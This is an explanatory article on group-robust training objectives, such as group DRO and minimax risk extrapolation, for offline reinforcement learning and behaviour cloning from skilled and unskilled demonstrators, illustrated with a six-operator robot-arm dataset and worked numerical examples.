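# Group-robust training on offline data from skilled and unskilled demonstrators

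## Background: learning from the records of many demonstrators

Group-robust training methods fit one model to data from several groups so that the model works acceptably on every group, not only on the average record. In robotics and other control problems, the groups are often demonstrators, the people or programs whose recorded behaviour serves as training data. A model fitted at once to the records of skilled and unskilled demonstrators can predict well for some demonstrators and badly for others, and an agent that relies on the model can then fail where its predictions are bad.

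Fixed records matter most where trial and error is too risky or expensive. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of medicine. No clinic would let a partly trained program experiment on patients, but the treatment histories of past patients already exist. These histories usually record the decisions of more than one clinician.

### Six operators and a robot arm

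Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a dataset for *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that is a convenient running example. Six people used smartphones to steer simulated robot arms over the internet while watching a video stream. In the Square task, the arm has to pick up a square nut and place it on a rod. Each person supplied 50 demonstrations. The researchers sorted the six by experience into two "better", two "okay" and two "worse" operators. The less experienced operators were slower. At 20 steps a second, demonstrations averaged 185 steps (about 9 seconds) for the better operators, 265 steps (13 seconds) for the okay ones and 357 steps (18 seconds) for the worse ones.

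At each step the *state*, s, describes the situation, including where the gripper is, how far its fingers are open, and where the nut lies. The *action*, a, is the operator's command. The simulator then produces the next state, s′, and a *reward*, r, which in this task is 1 if the nut is on the rod and 0 otherwise. A *trajectory* is the whole sequence of states and actions. A *policy*, π(a|s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. People follow policies only roughly, since they also act on memory and habit, so a policy learned from their data can do better if it has a memory of recent steps. On the Square data from all six operators, a policy with such a memory succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 53% for one that used only the current state.

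A *multi-demonstrator dataset* adds the demonstrator's identity to each record. Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write a record as (s, a, s′, r, e), where e is a number that identifies the demonstrator but doesn't indicate how, or how well, that demonstrator behaves.

### A policy or an environment model

The simplest way to learn from such records is to train a policy to copy them. *Behaviour cloning* treats this as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the policy predicts the demonstrator's action from the state. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual loss, the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded state-action pairs, which is small when the policy assigns high probability to the recorded actions. But a perfect copy of six operators fumbles the nut as often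 as they do. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that cloning often cannot surpass the behaviour in the data, which is a serious limit when that behaviour is not expert.

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses the recorded rewards to look for the policy with the highest expected total reward, still without any new trials. To do better than the operators, the policy has to act differently from them, so the algorithm must estimate what would have happened after actions that nobody took. This was hard with human data in 2021. On the six-operator Square data, Mandlekar and colleagues got success rates of 14% and under 1% from two standard offline algorithms, compared with 78% from cloning with memory.

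One way to make those estimates is to first learn an *environment model*, which predicts the next state and the reward from a state and an action. The designer then trains a policy by reinforcement learning, using the model as a simulator. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, did this for the video game Minecraft with 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors. Their agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long test episodes and obtained diamonds in 0.7%. A policy cloned from the same records, starting from the pretrained vision-language model Gemma 3, made the pickaxe in 11%.

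Learning how to act places different demands on the data than learning what actions cause. A recording of an unskilled operator knocking a nut off the table is a bad example of how to do the task, but it is still useful for learning what happens when a gripper hits a nut.

### Distribution shift

Why should it matter who produced a record, if all six operators used the same arm? The probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π gives the answer:

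p(τ) = d₀(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × T(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × T(s₂|s₁, a₁) × …

Here d₀ is the distribution of starting states and T is the dynamics, the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Both are the same for every operator, and only the factors π differ. These factors apply at every step, so small differences in habit lead to different states. One operator's records may be full of clean grasps, another's full of dropped nuts and second attempts. Each demonstrator therefore supplies a sample from a different distribution of states and actions. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution a model was fitted to and the one it has to perform on.

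*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. In *covariate shift*, the frequency of the inputs changes but the relation between input and output stays the same. In *concept shift*, that relation changes. An environment model faces mostly covariate shift if the recorded state includes everything important, because a nut falls the same way whoever drops it. Behaviour cloning faces both, because two operators in the same state may do different things. If one reaches for the nut from the left and the other from the right, a policy that minimises squared error will aim between them. Mandlekar and colleagues found that this sort of averaging hurt performance. When they replaced a policy that could represent several alternative actions with one that output a single action, success on the multi-operator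 data fell, with a relative drop of 58% on a two-arm task.

The states shift again when a new policy starts to act, since it will reach some that none of the demonstrators visited. Levine and colleagues present a bound on the mistakes this can cause for cloning. Suppose that every recorded state comes with the best action, and that the cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability ε on states like the recorded ones. Over a task of H steps, the best general bound on the expected number of mistakes grows as H²ε. If the policy could instead train on the states it visits itself, with correct actions supplied there, the bound would grow only as Hε. The extra factor of H arises because one early mistake can put the policy in an unfamiliar state, where ε no longer applies and it may keep making mistakes until the end. For H = 357 and ε = 0.001, ignoring a constant factor, the first bound is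 127 mistakes and the second is about a third of a mistake. These are worst cases, but they assume that every recorded action is the best one, which is optimistic for a dataset in which a third of the demonstrations come from inexperienced operators.

With an environment model, the problem takes another form, called *model exploitation*. The model is unreliable on transitions that the data does not cover, and some of its errors there will make bad actions look successful. For example, it may predict that a careless flick of the gripper lands the nut on the rod. As *RENEW* (2026), a study of repairing learned world models, points out, training rewards the policy for finding such errors. One remedy is to keep collecting data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, describes a system that feeds the updated policy's trials back into the model,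 because a fixed simulator fails most often on states that a changed policy visits. Purely offline training cannot collect new data, so the remaining options are to keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, as Hafner and colleagues do with a penalty for departing from a cloned policy, or to make the model itself less fragile.

### Risk and pooled training

To speak of a model as good for one demonstrator and poor for another, one needs a measure for each. The *risk* of a model with parameters θ on demonstrator e is its average loss on that demonstrator's data:

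Rₑ(θ) = average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over the records (x, y) of demonstrator e

For an environment model, x is a state and an action, and y is the next state and the reward. For behaviour cloning, x is the state and y is the action. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction f(x; θ) is from y.

*Pooled training*, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation, ignores e and minimises the average loss over all records. If demonstrator e supplied nₑ records out of a total of N, that average is

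Rpool(θ) = Σₑ (nₑ / N) × Rₑ(θ)

So pooled training weights each demonstrator by their number of records, and in the running example the slowest people have the most records. The following figures are the average lengths that Mandlekar and colleagues report, multiplied by 50 demonstrations per demonstrator.

| Operators | Average steps per demonstration | Records per operator | Weight of each operator |
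|---|---|---|---|
| Two better | 185 | 9,250 | 11.5% |
| Two okay | 265 | 13,250 | 16.4% |
| Two worse | 357 | 17,850 | 22.1% |

Although every operator gave the same number of demonstrations, pooled training weights an inexperienced operator nearly twice as heavily as an experienced one. A change that lowers the risk on an inexperienced operator by 0.10 therefore reduces the pooled training loss as long as it raises the risk on an experienced operator by less than 0.19.

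Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, tested on the same operators whether evening out the weights solves the problem. They trained cloned policies on sets of Square demonstrations, half from the better pair and half from the worse pair. The usual sampling method gave the worse pair 66% of the training sequences. From the value of each pair's demonstrations on their own, the researchers predicted how many demonstrations the mixed set should need to reach a given success rate, and it needed 13% more. When they retrained with every demonstration drawn equally often, the mixed set needed 14% more than predicted, compared with 15% for the usual method in the same experiment. Unequal weights therefore explain little of the extra data needed here. The results fit an explanation based on speed, in which fast and slow operators give a policy conflicting actions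 for the same input.

Pooling can also help, depending on the learner. In the 2021 experiments, adding 100 demonstrations from the worse operators to 100 from the better ones cut the success rate of simple cloning on Square from 59% to 47%, but raised that of cloning with memory from 66% to 73%. This is a reason not to discard the unskilled data on principle.

### What is known about the demonstrators

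How much a designer can do about this depends on what the dataset records about its sources. At one extreme, someone has merged the logs and lost the source names. Pooled training still works, but the designer can't compute Rₑ without knowing which records belong to e.

At the other extreme, the designer knows how good each demonstrator is, or even how good each record is. Many methods use this information, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) lists several that reweight demonstrations, or single state-action pairs, by a confidence or reliability signal. But someone has to supply or estimate that signal. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider it demanding and often impractical to require optimality labels or advance knowledge of expertise when the data comes from large or uncontrolled sources. Their example is driving data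 from electric vehicles, whose drivers vary widely in skill.

In the intermediate case, the designer knows who produced each record but not how skilled that person is. Clark and colleagues call this the most natural setting for data from several human operators. Identity is easy to record because an operator logs in or a car has an owner, whereas judging skill takes an expert's time, and the judgement may hold for only one task. *I3L* (2026), a study of robots that learn from human corrections, tracked three operators of differing experience through 75 episodes each. The share of the work in which the human had to step in fell from 35% to 20% for one operator and from 16% to 15% for another, a difference that a merged log would have hidden.

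Knowing who gave a demonstration also provides information that a skill label misses, because two people with the same label can have incompatible habits. Guo and colleagues found that, with 40 demonstrations, policies trained on data from one better operator had about 1.8 times the odds of success of a policy trained on data from both better operators.

Robust objectives are designed for this middle case. Group DRO minimises the risk of the worst-off group, and the variance penalty discourages differences between the groups' risks. Both require the label e to compute each Rₑ, but not information about who is skilled. Some methods that estimate skill also start from this label. Pan and colleagues, for instance, train a classifier to predict which demonstrator produced a record and use it to infer each person's expertise. They ask an expert a few questions to determine which end of the scale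 represents greater expertise.

### In what sense a robust objective is a safeguard

The plainest robust objective replaces the weighted average by a maximum. It chooses θ to make the largest of the risks, maxₑ Rₑ(θ), as small as possible. This buys a definite guarantee. If the model later has to serve some new mixture of the same demonstrators, its risk is a weighted average of the Rₑ, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. So the worst risk among the demonstrators caps the risk on every mixture of them, however the proportions change. (With finite data the cap holds for the true risks, of which the measured ones are estimates.)

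That is a different goal from good average performance, and the two can conflict. Suppose environment model A has a risk of 0.10 on five of the six operators and 0.60 on the sixth, who is one of the better pair, while model B has a risk of 0.25 on all six. Under the weights in the table, the pooled risk is about 0.16 for A and 0.25 for B, so pooled training selects A. The worst-case objective selects B, although B is less accurate for five of the six operators. B may still be the better choice, because a policy trained inside the model may spend much of its time in situations that only the sixth operator's records cover, such as a fast, clean approach to the rod, and A is inaccurate there. But the policy may never reach those situations, in which case B's lower accuracy on the other five operators brings no benefit.

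The cap covers only mixtures of the demonstrators in the data, and a newly trained policy is usually not such a mixture, since it reaches states that none of them visited. Protection for such a policy needs a further assumption, for instance that new differences will resemble those already seen between demonstrators. The cap also applies to prediction loss, which is only loosely related to whether the nut ends up on the rod. When Mandlekar and colleagues picked the version of a cloned policy with the lowest validation loss, its success rate was between 10% and 100% below that of the best version from the same training run.

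## Finding where a pooled model fails and deciding what should be equal

Robust objectives usually lower average accuracy somewhat, so it makes sense to check first whether the pooled model has a problem they could solve. The check requires only demonstrator labels and some extra training runs.

### A table of losses

The designer sets aside a few whole trajectories from each demonstrator, trains the pooled model on the rest, and computes the risk Rₑ on the trajectories set aside. Setting aside single steps wouldn't work, because neighbouring steps are almost identical. A model trained on steps 100 and 102 of a demonstration will do well on step 101 even if it has learned nothing general.

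Next, the designer retrains the model once per demonstrator, each time leaving out all of that person's records (the *held-out demonstrator*) and measuring the risk on those records. This roughly indicates how well the model will cope with unfamiliar behaviour, which a new policy is bound to produce. Training a separate model on each demonstrator's records alone helps to explain the other figures. Here are invented results for four demonstrators.

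| Demonstrator | Risk of the pooled model | Risk of a model trained without this demonstrator | Risk of a model trained on this demonstrator alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.41 |

Demonstrator A needs no attention, since the model can learn nearly everything about A's records from the others'. The pooled model's risk on B is almost as low, but it rises to 0.55 when B's records are left out of training, so B must reach situations that the others do not cover. A new policy may also reach such situations. A model trained only on C's records predicts them well, but the pooled model does not. No model predicts D's records well.

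Four common causes of such gaps are few records, narrow coverage, limited model capacity and noisy behaviour. B's figures point to narrow coverage in everyone else's data. C's suggest that the model is too small to fit everybody and that pooled training neglects C, in which case a larger model should close the gap. (For a cloned policy there is another possibility. C may act differently from the others in the same states, and then size won't help.)

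Either too few records or noise could explain D's figures. To find out which, the designer can retrain on half of D's records. If the risk rises sharply, more data from D would probably help. If it barely changes, most of the loss is probably *irreducible noise*, the part that no model could remove. Erratic actions raise a cloned policy's loss directly, because the policy has to predict them. An environment model receives the action as an input, so erratic actions raise its loss only if they lead to events that are hard to predict, such as collisions.

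Pace, Yèche and colleagues (2023), in *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding*, class incomplete coverage and an unsuitable type of model as structural errors, which more data of the same kind would not fix. They focus mainly on another structural error, which arises when demonstrators act on information missing from the records.

The table is also less precise than the number of records suggests. Five test demonstrations of 200 steps each are closer to five independent observations than to a thousand, and one odd demonstration can move the average. Leaving out one demonstrator can also understate that person's importance if a similar demonstrator remains. If the designer leaves out one of the two better operators in the Square data, the model can still learn fast, clean work from the other, so leaving out both is a harder test.

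The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends running the full task as well as measuring prediction loss, since a low loss does not guarantee success. The possible causes it lists for failed imitation include the length of the policy's memory and the training settings, as well as coverage and distribution shift.

### How an environment model fails

Skilled operators tend to visit a narrow range of states. They line up the gripper, grasp the nut once and lower it onto the rod. An environment model trained only on their demonstrations has little data on tilted grasps or nuts lying against the wall, so it must extrapolate in those states. Some of its predictions there will be too optimistic, and the policy will learn to favor them, which is called model exploitation.

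A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a search compares 100 plans inside the model. Fifty stay among the recorded states and have a true success rate of 50%, which the model's estimates typically miss by 1 percentage point. The other fifty leave the recorded states and have a true success rate of 40%, which the estimates typically miss by 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will be about 52% among the plans that stay and about 62% among the plans that leave. The search will choose a plan that leaves the recorded states more than 99 times in 100, even though all of those plans are worse.

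*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied this failure in 31 simulated tasks using DreamerV3, a system that trains its policy entirely inside a learned environment model. One agent collected its own data as it learned. A second agent started from different random settings and learned offline from everything the first had collected. In a simple maze, only the first agent reached the goal, although both had the same data. The places along the first agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the data, compared with 54.5 for the second agent's route. Because the second agent could not try out its model's optimistic predictions and correct the wrong ones, as the first had, it drifted into unfamiliar places, where bad predictions led to further bad actions.

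Expert data made the problem worse. When the researchers trained offline agents only on the later half of the first agent's data, from its more skilled period, the environment model had a significantly larger loss on the states the new policies visited, and the policies scored lower. Clark and colleagues also found that models trained on experienced demonstrators did worst on held-out demonstrators.

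Data from a program that deliberately explored generally helped the offline agents, but on two hard tasks, agents trained only on exploration data scored much lower than those trained on task-oriented data. On one of these, a four-legged running task, a mixture of exploration and task-oriented data worked better than task-oriented data alone. This supports keeping unskilled demonstrators, but only indirectly, because the program sought out situations that its model predicted badly, while a novice's mistakes are not deliberate.

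But a better environment model may not be enough. When Chen and colleagues gave the offline agents the same environment model as the online agent, performance still fell, by amounts that varied with the task. A high loss can also be harmless if the prediction errors concern details irrelevant to the task. Trials of the policy are therefore needed to establish whether exploitation happens where the per-demonstrator table shows it could.

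### How a cloned policy fails

A cloned policy does not exploit errors in a simulator, but pooling causes it another problem. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, cloning produces the following policy, as Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, point out:

π_clone(a|s) = Σₑ p(e|s) × πₑ(a|s)

Here πₑ is the policy of demonstrator e, and p(e|s) is the share of the records in state s that came from e. The clone is a mixture of the demonstrators' policies, with weights p(e|s) that vary by state. In states that only novices visited, the clone behaves like a novice. *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024) treats this as confounding, because the demonstrator's unobserved identity affects both the states in the data and the actions taken there.

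The mixture can be much worse than the average demonstrator. Suppose a task requires ten independent correct decisions. One demonstrator chooses correctly with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.3, and each supplies half the records for every decision.

| | Chance of a correct decision | Chance that all ten are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled demonstrator | 0.9 | 35% |
| Unskilled demonstrator | 0.3 | 0.0006% |
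| Average of the two demonstrators | | 17% |
| Clone of the pooled records | 0.6 | 0.6% |

A demonstrator's attempt is skilled or unskilled from start to finish. The clone in effect tosses a coin before each decision to choose whom to copy, and it almost never draws the skilled demonstrator often enough. (Always taking the most likely action would solve this particular example, though not every case.)

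Giving the clone memory would also help. After one correct decision, the attempt is three times as likely to be the skilled demonstrator's as the unskilled one's, so a clone that remembers the decision gets the next one right with probability 0.75. After two correct decisions, that probability rises to 0.84. Its probability of getting all ten right is 17%, which equals the demonstrators' average.

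Zhan and colleagues trained two policies to reach the corner of a 10-by-10 grid reasonably fast while making a clone of the pair as slow as possible. Each step lost one point. The two policies lost an average of 15.27 points and their clone lost 45.18, compared with 9 for the best possible policy. Ordinary demonstrators do not try to slow down a policy that imitates them, so this result shows how bad the mixture can get but is little evidence of how bad it usually is.

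### Evidence from human operators

The 2021 six-operator study by Mandlekar and colleagues is still a useful test of what happens with human demonstrators. These are the success rates on the Square task for cloning with and without a memory of recent steps.

| Training demonstrations | Cloning without memory | Cloning with memory |
|---|---|---|
| 100 better | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| 100 okay | 27.3% | 45.3% |
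| 100 worse | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| 100 better and 100 okay | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| 100 better and 100 worse | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| 200 from one experienced operator | 78.7% | 84.0% |

The worse pair's demonstrations hurt plain cloning but helped cloning with memory, which gained almost as much from them as from the okay pair's. Each figure averages the best versions from three training runs, and the 73.3% has a spread of about 6 points, so the gain is less certain than the decimals suggest. The results were similarly split on the easier Can task, in which the arm moves a drink can between bins. Plain cloning fell from 83.3% to 76.0%, while cloning with memory, which had almost no room to improve, rose from 99.3% to 100%.

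Memory may reverse the effect because recent steps show whose style the policy is following, which lets it stay consistent as in the ten-decision example. The study did not test this hypothesis. The memory in these experiments covers only ten steps, or half a second, which is too short to include an earlier missed grasp but long enough to show how fast the arm is moving. Consistency cannot explain the whole gain, because memory in the example only restores the clone to the demonstrators' average, whereas here the mixed data beat the better operators' data alone. The rest of the gain may come from having twice as much data, or from seeing the worse operators recover from mistakes.

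More recent experiments support the part about speed. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) separate differences in the path operators take from differences in how fast they move along it. They trained a small model to predict the usual speed in each situation, then slowed down or sped up short segments of each demonstration to match, leaving the different paths in the data. The average score on four real tasks rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same gain as from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. The method does not suit tasks like table tennis, in which varying speed is part of the skill, and it doesn't remove pointless pauses.

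Guo and colleagues returned to the Square data in 2026, using cloning with memory. With the usual time limit of 25 seconds, a training set from the worse pair had to be 1.55 times as large as one from the better pair to give the same success rate. With a limit of 100 seconds, the ratio fell to 1.11, because many policies trained on slow operators completed the task but took longer than 25 seconds. On the Can task, the longer limit reduced the ratio less, from 1.88 to 1.61. Before blaming unskilled data for a failure, a designer should therefore check whether the policy just ran out of time.

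In the same experiments, adding worse demonstrations to a set of better ones raised the success rate at every size tested. Adding 40 worse demonstrations to 40 better ones helped about as much as adding 18 better ones. But with 100 demonstrations in total and a 100-second limit, an even mixture succeeded 47% of the time, below both the better pair alone (57%) and the worse pair alone (52%). So these novices' data was useful, but combining it with the experts' data still wasted some of it.

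*Geometric Entropy* (2026) suggests that the right amount of variety in demonstrations depends on how well the policy already performs. In its tests, success rose and then fell as the demonstrated paths became more varied. Very uniform demonstrations gave the policy no guidance for unusual starting positions. With larger datasets, more consistent demonstrations worked better, since the data already covered more starting positions.

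### Equal prediction or equal imitation

Suppose that the table does show a gap. Whether the designer should try to remove it depends on what the model predicts.

For an environment model, equally good prediction is a coherent aim. Since the operators share the same dynamics T, a perfect model would have the lowest possible risk on all six at once, provided that the recorded state includes everything relevant. Improving the model for one operator would not have to make it worse for another. (Those lowest risks may still differ, because some operators reach states with more random outcomes, so the fairer quantity to equalise is *excess loss*, a model's loss minus that of a reference model on the same data.)

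Conflicts between operators arise in practice because real models have limited capacity and data. Learning to predict how a dropped nut bounces might make a small model less accurate near the rod. This tradeoff is often worthwhile even if a good policy never drops the nut, because a policy in training starts out clumsy and passes through many novice-like states. The case for modelling every novice accident is weaker if the designer starts from a competent cloned policy and keeps the new one close to it.

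Cloned policies are different, because two operators with different habits have no single best policy to predict them both. Equal imitation loss asks the model to copy the novice as faithfully as the expert. The ten-decision example shows the damage. If the clone chooses correctly with probability q, its average −log loss on each demonstrator is

R_skilled = −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q)

R_unskilled = −0.3 log q − 0.7 log(1 − q)

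Pooled training gives q = 0.6, with a risk of 0.55 on the skilled demonstrator and 0.79 on the unskilled one. A robust objective therefore treats the unskilled demonstrator as the worst-off group. Minimising the larger risk gives q = 0.5, the only value at which the two risks are equal, at 0.69 each. This meets the robust objective but cuts the clone's chance of succeeding on all ten decisions from 0.6% to 0.1%.

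Designers sometimes want a model to imitate every demonstrator faithfully. For example, software that simulates traffic to test a new junction has to reproduce bad drivers as well as good ones. Such a model should receive the demonstrator's identity as an input, so that it can imitate each driver separately without averaging them. But for a policy whose job is to put the nut on the rod, imitating the worst operator well has no value in itself.

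### When demonstrators know something the records do not contain

The argument for equal prediction assumes that all demonstrators share one environment as the records describe it. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, gives a precise version of this premise, called an *exclusion restriction*. Once the current observation and the action are known, the demonstrator's identity has no further bearing on the next observation. In the present notation,

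p(s′|s, a, e) = p(s′|s, a)

Schur applies this premise to a harder problem, in which the records show what happened and who was in control but not which actions they took. For example, a video might show a television that keeps changing channel. Nobody can tell from one viewer's recordings whether the set is faulty or the viewer is using a remote control. But if the channel changes much more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the set only through their actions, the difference must come from what they do.

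Schur proves that, with enough variety among demonstrators, the data determine the hidden actions, their effects and each demonstrator's policy, except for the names of the actions. A few records with known actions supply the names. The result assumes unlimited data and considerable variety. With two possible actions, for every observation some demonstrator must always take the first action and another must always take the second. The pair with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3 would not qualify. If two actions have the same effect in some state, no amount of variety can distinguish them there.

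Most multi-demonstrator datasets record the actions, so the designer can test the exclusion restriction by training two environment models, one that receives s and a and another that also receives e. If the restriction holds, e should not improve predictions on held-out trajectories. An improvement suggests that the recorded state is missing something, but a small model may also use e to specialise, so the comparison is worth repeating with a larger model.

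The premise fails when demonstrators respond to something nobody recorded. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) gives the example of road conditions that affect both a driver's braking and the chance of an accident. Suppose a bend is icy half the time and the records do not mention ice. On ice, the chance of an accident is 20% if the driver brakes and 40% if not. On a dry road, the chances are 1% and 2%. Braking therefore halves the risk in both conditions.

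An experienced driver notices ice and brakes 90% of the time on icy roads but only 10% of the time on dry ones. The driver's records don't include ice, and they show accidents on 18% of the occasions with braking and 6% of those without. An environment model that fits these records perfectly predicts that braking triples the risk, and a policy trained in it will learn not to brake. A novice who never notices ice and brakes at random half the time has accidents on 10.5% of the occasions with braking and 21% of those without, which are the true accident rates averaged over the weather. The novice's data is better evidence about what braking does, because skilled drivers also respond to conditions that the records leave out.

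In this situation, equal prediction is no longer a coherent aim. The two drivers' records show different results for the same action in the same recorded state, so no single function can fit both. A robust objective will produce a compromise between 18% and 10.5%, and there is no reason to expect that compromise to be right. Adding e to the model would reveal the problem by improving the predictions. But this test would miss the problem if both drivers noticed ice equally well, because their records would then match and be wrong in the same way.

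Pace and colleagues show that more data cannot settle the matter by constructing two possible worlds that produce exactly the same records but have different best actions. Only one of these worlds has a hidden factor, which influences both the action and the reward. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, a 2022 paper on the same problem, mentions genetic conditions and socio-economic status as factors in medicine that may affect both treatment and later health but be missing from the records.

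Missing information also harms cloned policies, since behaviour that made sense to the operator can look random given only what the policy observes. In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues, 2026), 18 novices used a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. One group saw the hand as a set of points, with those on the thumb and index finger highlighted, and succeeded in 441 of 600 trials. A group that saw the hand's real shape succeeded in 320. Yet a policy that observed the scene as a cloud of 3D points learned less from the more successful group's demonstrations and completed the task only 46.3% of the time. A policy that observed the points on the hand and two on the mug reached 57.3% with the same demonstrations. The two policies also differed in design, so the change in what they observed may not explain the whole gain.

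The simplest remedy is to record what the demonstrators could see, but the designer has to arrange this before collecting the data. For existing records, Liao and colleagues recover the true effects of actions using other recorded variables, for instance one that influences the action and affects the outcome only through that action. Where no such variable exists, Pace and colleagues train several models that explain the records equally well with different hidden factors, and penalise the policy for choosing an action when the models' estimates of its value differ.

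## Choosing a robust objective

Pooled training fixes each demonstrator's weight in advance, in proportion to the number of records they contributed. A robust objective sets the weights by risk, giving more to demonstrators whose data the model predicts badly. How much more depends on whether the designer assumes that future data will be a new mixture of the same demonstrators' data or that it may be more extreme than any of theirs. The same formulas can be used to clone policies, but they are better suited to training an environment model, because imitating skilled and unskilled demonstrators equally well is often a bad aim.

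### Group DRO

Group DRO is the worst-case objective introduced earlier, which guards against any mixture of the training demonstrators. With a weight wₑ on each of the M demonstrators, it minimises the following:

R_DRO(θ) = max over w of Σₑ wₑRₑ(θ), where every wₑ ≥ 0 and Σₑ wₑ = 1

This equals maxₑ Rₑ(θ), the risk on the worst-predicted demonstrator.

The obvious way to minimise it is to find the worst group at each step and train on that group alone. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm shifts the weights gradually:

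1. Start with weights qₑ that add up to 1, for instance 1/M each.
2. Pick a demonstrator e at random, then one of e's records, and compute the model's loss ℓ on it.
3. Multiply qₑ by exp(ηℓ), where η is a small step size, and divide all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Take a gradient step on θ to reduce ℓ, with the step size multiplied by qₑ.
5. Return to step 2.

A demonstrator's weight therefore grows exponentially with accumulated loss. Suppose five demonstrators have risks of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and η is 1, a large value that makes the effect easy to see. After one round in which each demonstrator comes up once, the worst-predicted one has 24% of the weight and the best-predicted one has 16%. If the risks stayed the same for ten rounds, the shares would be 64% and 1%. In practice, the worst-predicted demonstrator's risk falls as the model improves on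 it, and another may become the worst-predicted and start to gain weight.

Sagawa and colleagues report that the algorithm takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. They also prove that its worst-group risk approaches the best achievable value at a rate of 1/√T over T steps, but the proof assumes convex losses, so it doesn't cover neural networks.

Choosing fixed weights, for example by counting every demonstrator equally, may not give the same model as group DRO. With convex losses, some set of fixed weights does, but finding it is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points where one model has a worst loss of 0.6, but every fixed weighting leads to a model with a worst loss of 1.0.

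Their experiments support this. In one dataset of 4,795 training photographs of birds, only 56 show waterbirds on land, and a model trained on the pooled data learns to judge the bird partly by the background. Accuracy on the worst group was 63.7% with pooled training, 88.0% with equal group weights and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy was 97.0%, 95.1% and 93.5%, respectively. On a language task, equal weights slightly lowered worst-group accuracy, from 66.4% to 64.8%, while group DRO raised it to 77.7%. These gains depended on keeping the networks from fitting their training data perfectly.

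More groups also require more data. *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán, 2024) gives the known worst-case requirement for convex losses as roughly (C + M)/ε² records, where C depends on the model and the loss, and ε is the acceptable error in the worst risk. Doubling the number of demonstrators, M, thus at most doubles the requirement, while halving ε quadruples it. If a few groups always have clearly higher risks than the rest, the number of records the paper's algorithm needs depends mainly on those few. But these results assume that the learner can request new records from any group. With a fixed dataset, giving a high weight to a novice who provided 50 demonstrations only makes the learner use the same 50 more intensively.

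### Extrapolating beyond the demonstrators

Group DRO's guarantee covers only mixtures of the demonstrators, but a half-trained policy may drop the nut more often than any of them. *Minimax risk extrapolation* (MM-REx), which Krueger and colleagues introduced in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, goes further by allowing weights to be negative, down to a limit of −α:

R_MM(θ) = max over w of Σₑ wₑRₑ(θ), where every wₑ ≥ −α and Σₑ wₑ = 1

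The maximum puts −α on every demonstrator except the worst-predicted one, which gives

R_MM(θ) = (1 + Mα) maxₑ Rₑ(θ) − α Σₑ Rₑ(θ)

With α = 0, this is group DRO. Suppose instead that α = 0.5 and a model has risks of 0.7 and 0.3 on two demonstrators. The worst-case weights are 1.5 and −0.5, so the extrapolated risk is 1.5 × 0.7 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.9, which is higher than either training risk. A second model with a risk of 0.5 on both demonstrators has an extrapolated risk of 1.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and would have the same risk under any weights that add up to 1.

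Group DRO also favors the second model, but the two objectives can disagree. Suppose model A has risks of 0.5 and 0.3 on the two demonstrators' data, and model B has a risk of 0.55 on both. Group DRO selects A, whose worst risk is lower. MM-REx selects B, even though it fits both demonstrators' data worse, because B's equal risks give it an extrapolated risk of 0.55, compared with 0.6 for A.

Negative weights can describe a demonstrator who could not exist. Suppose that one operator drops the nut in 10% of attempts and another in 30%. Weights of −0.5 and 1.5 describe a plausible operator who drops it in 40% of attempts, and weights of 1.5 and −0.5 describe one who never drops it. Weights of 2 and −1 give an impossible drop rate of −10%. The problem usually appears at less extreme weights, because any state that only the negatively weighted operator visited gets a negative probability. The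 extrapolated mixture then matches no real demonstrator, and the objective is no longer a worst case over possible data.

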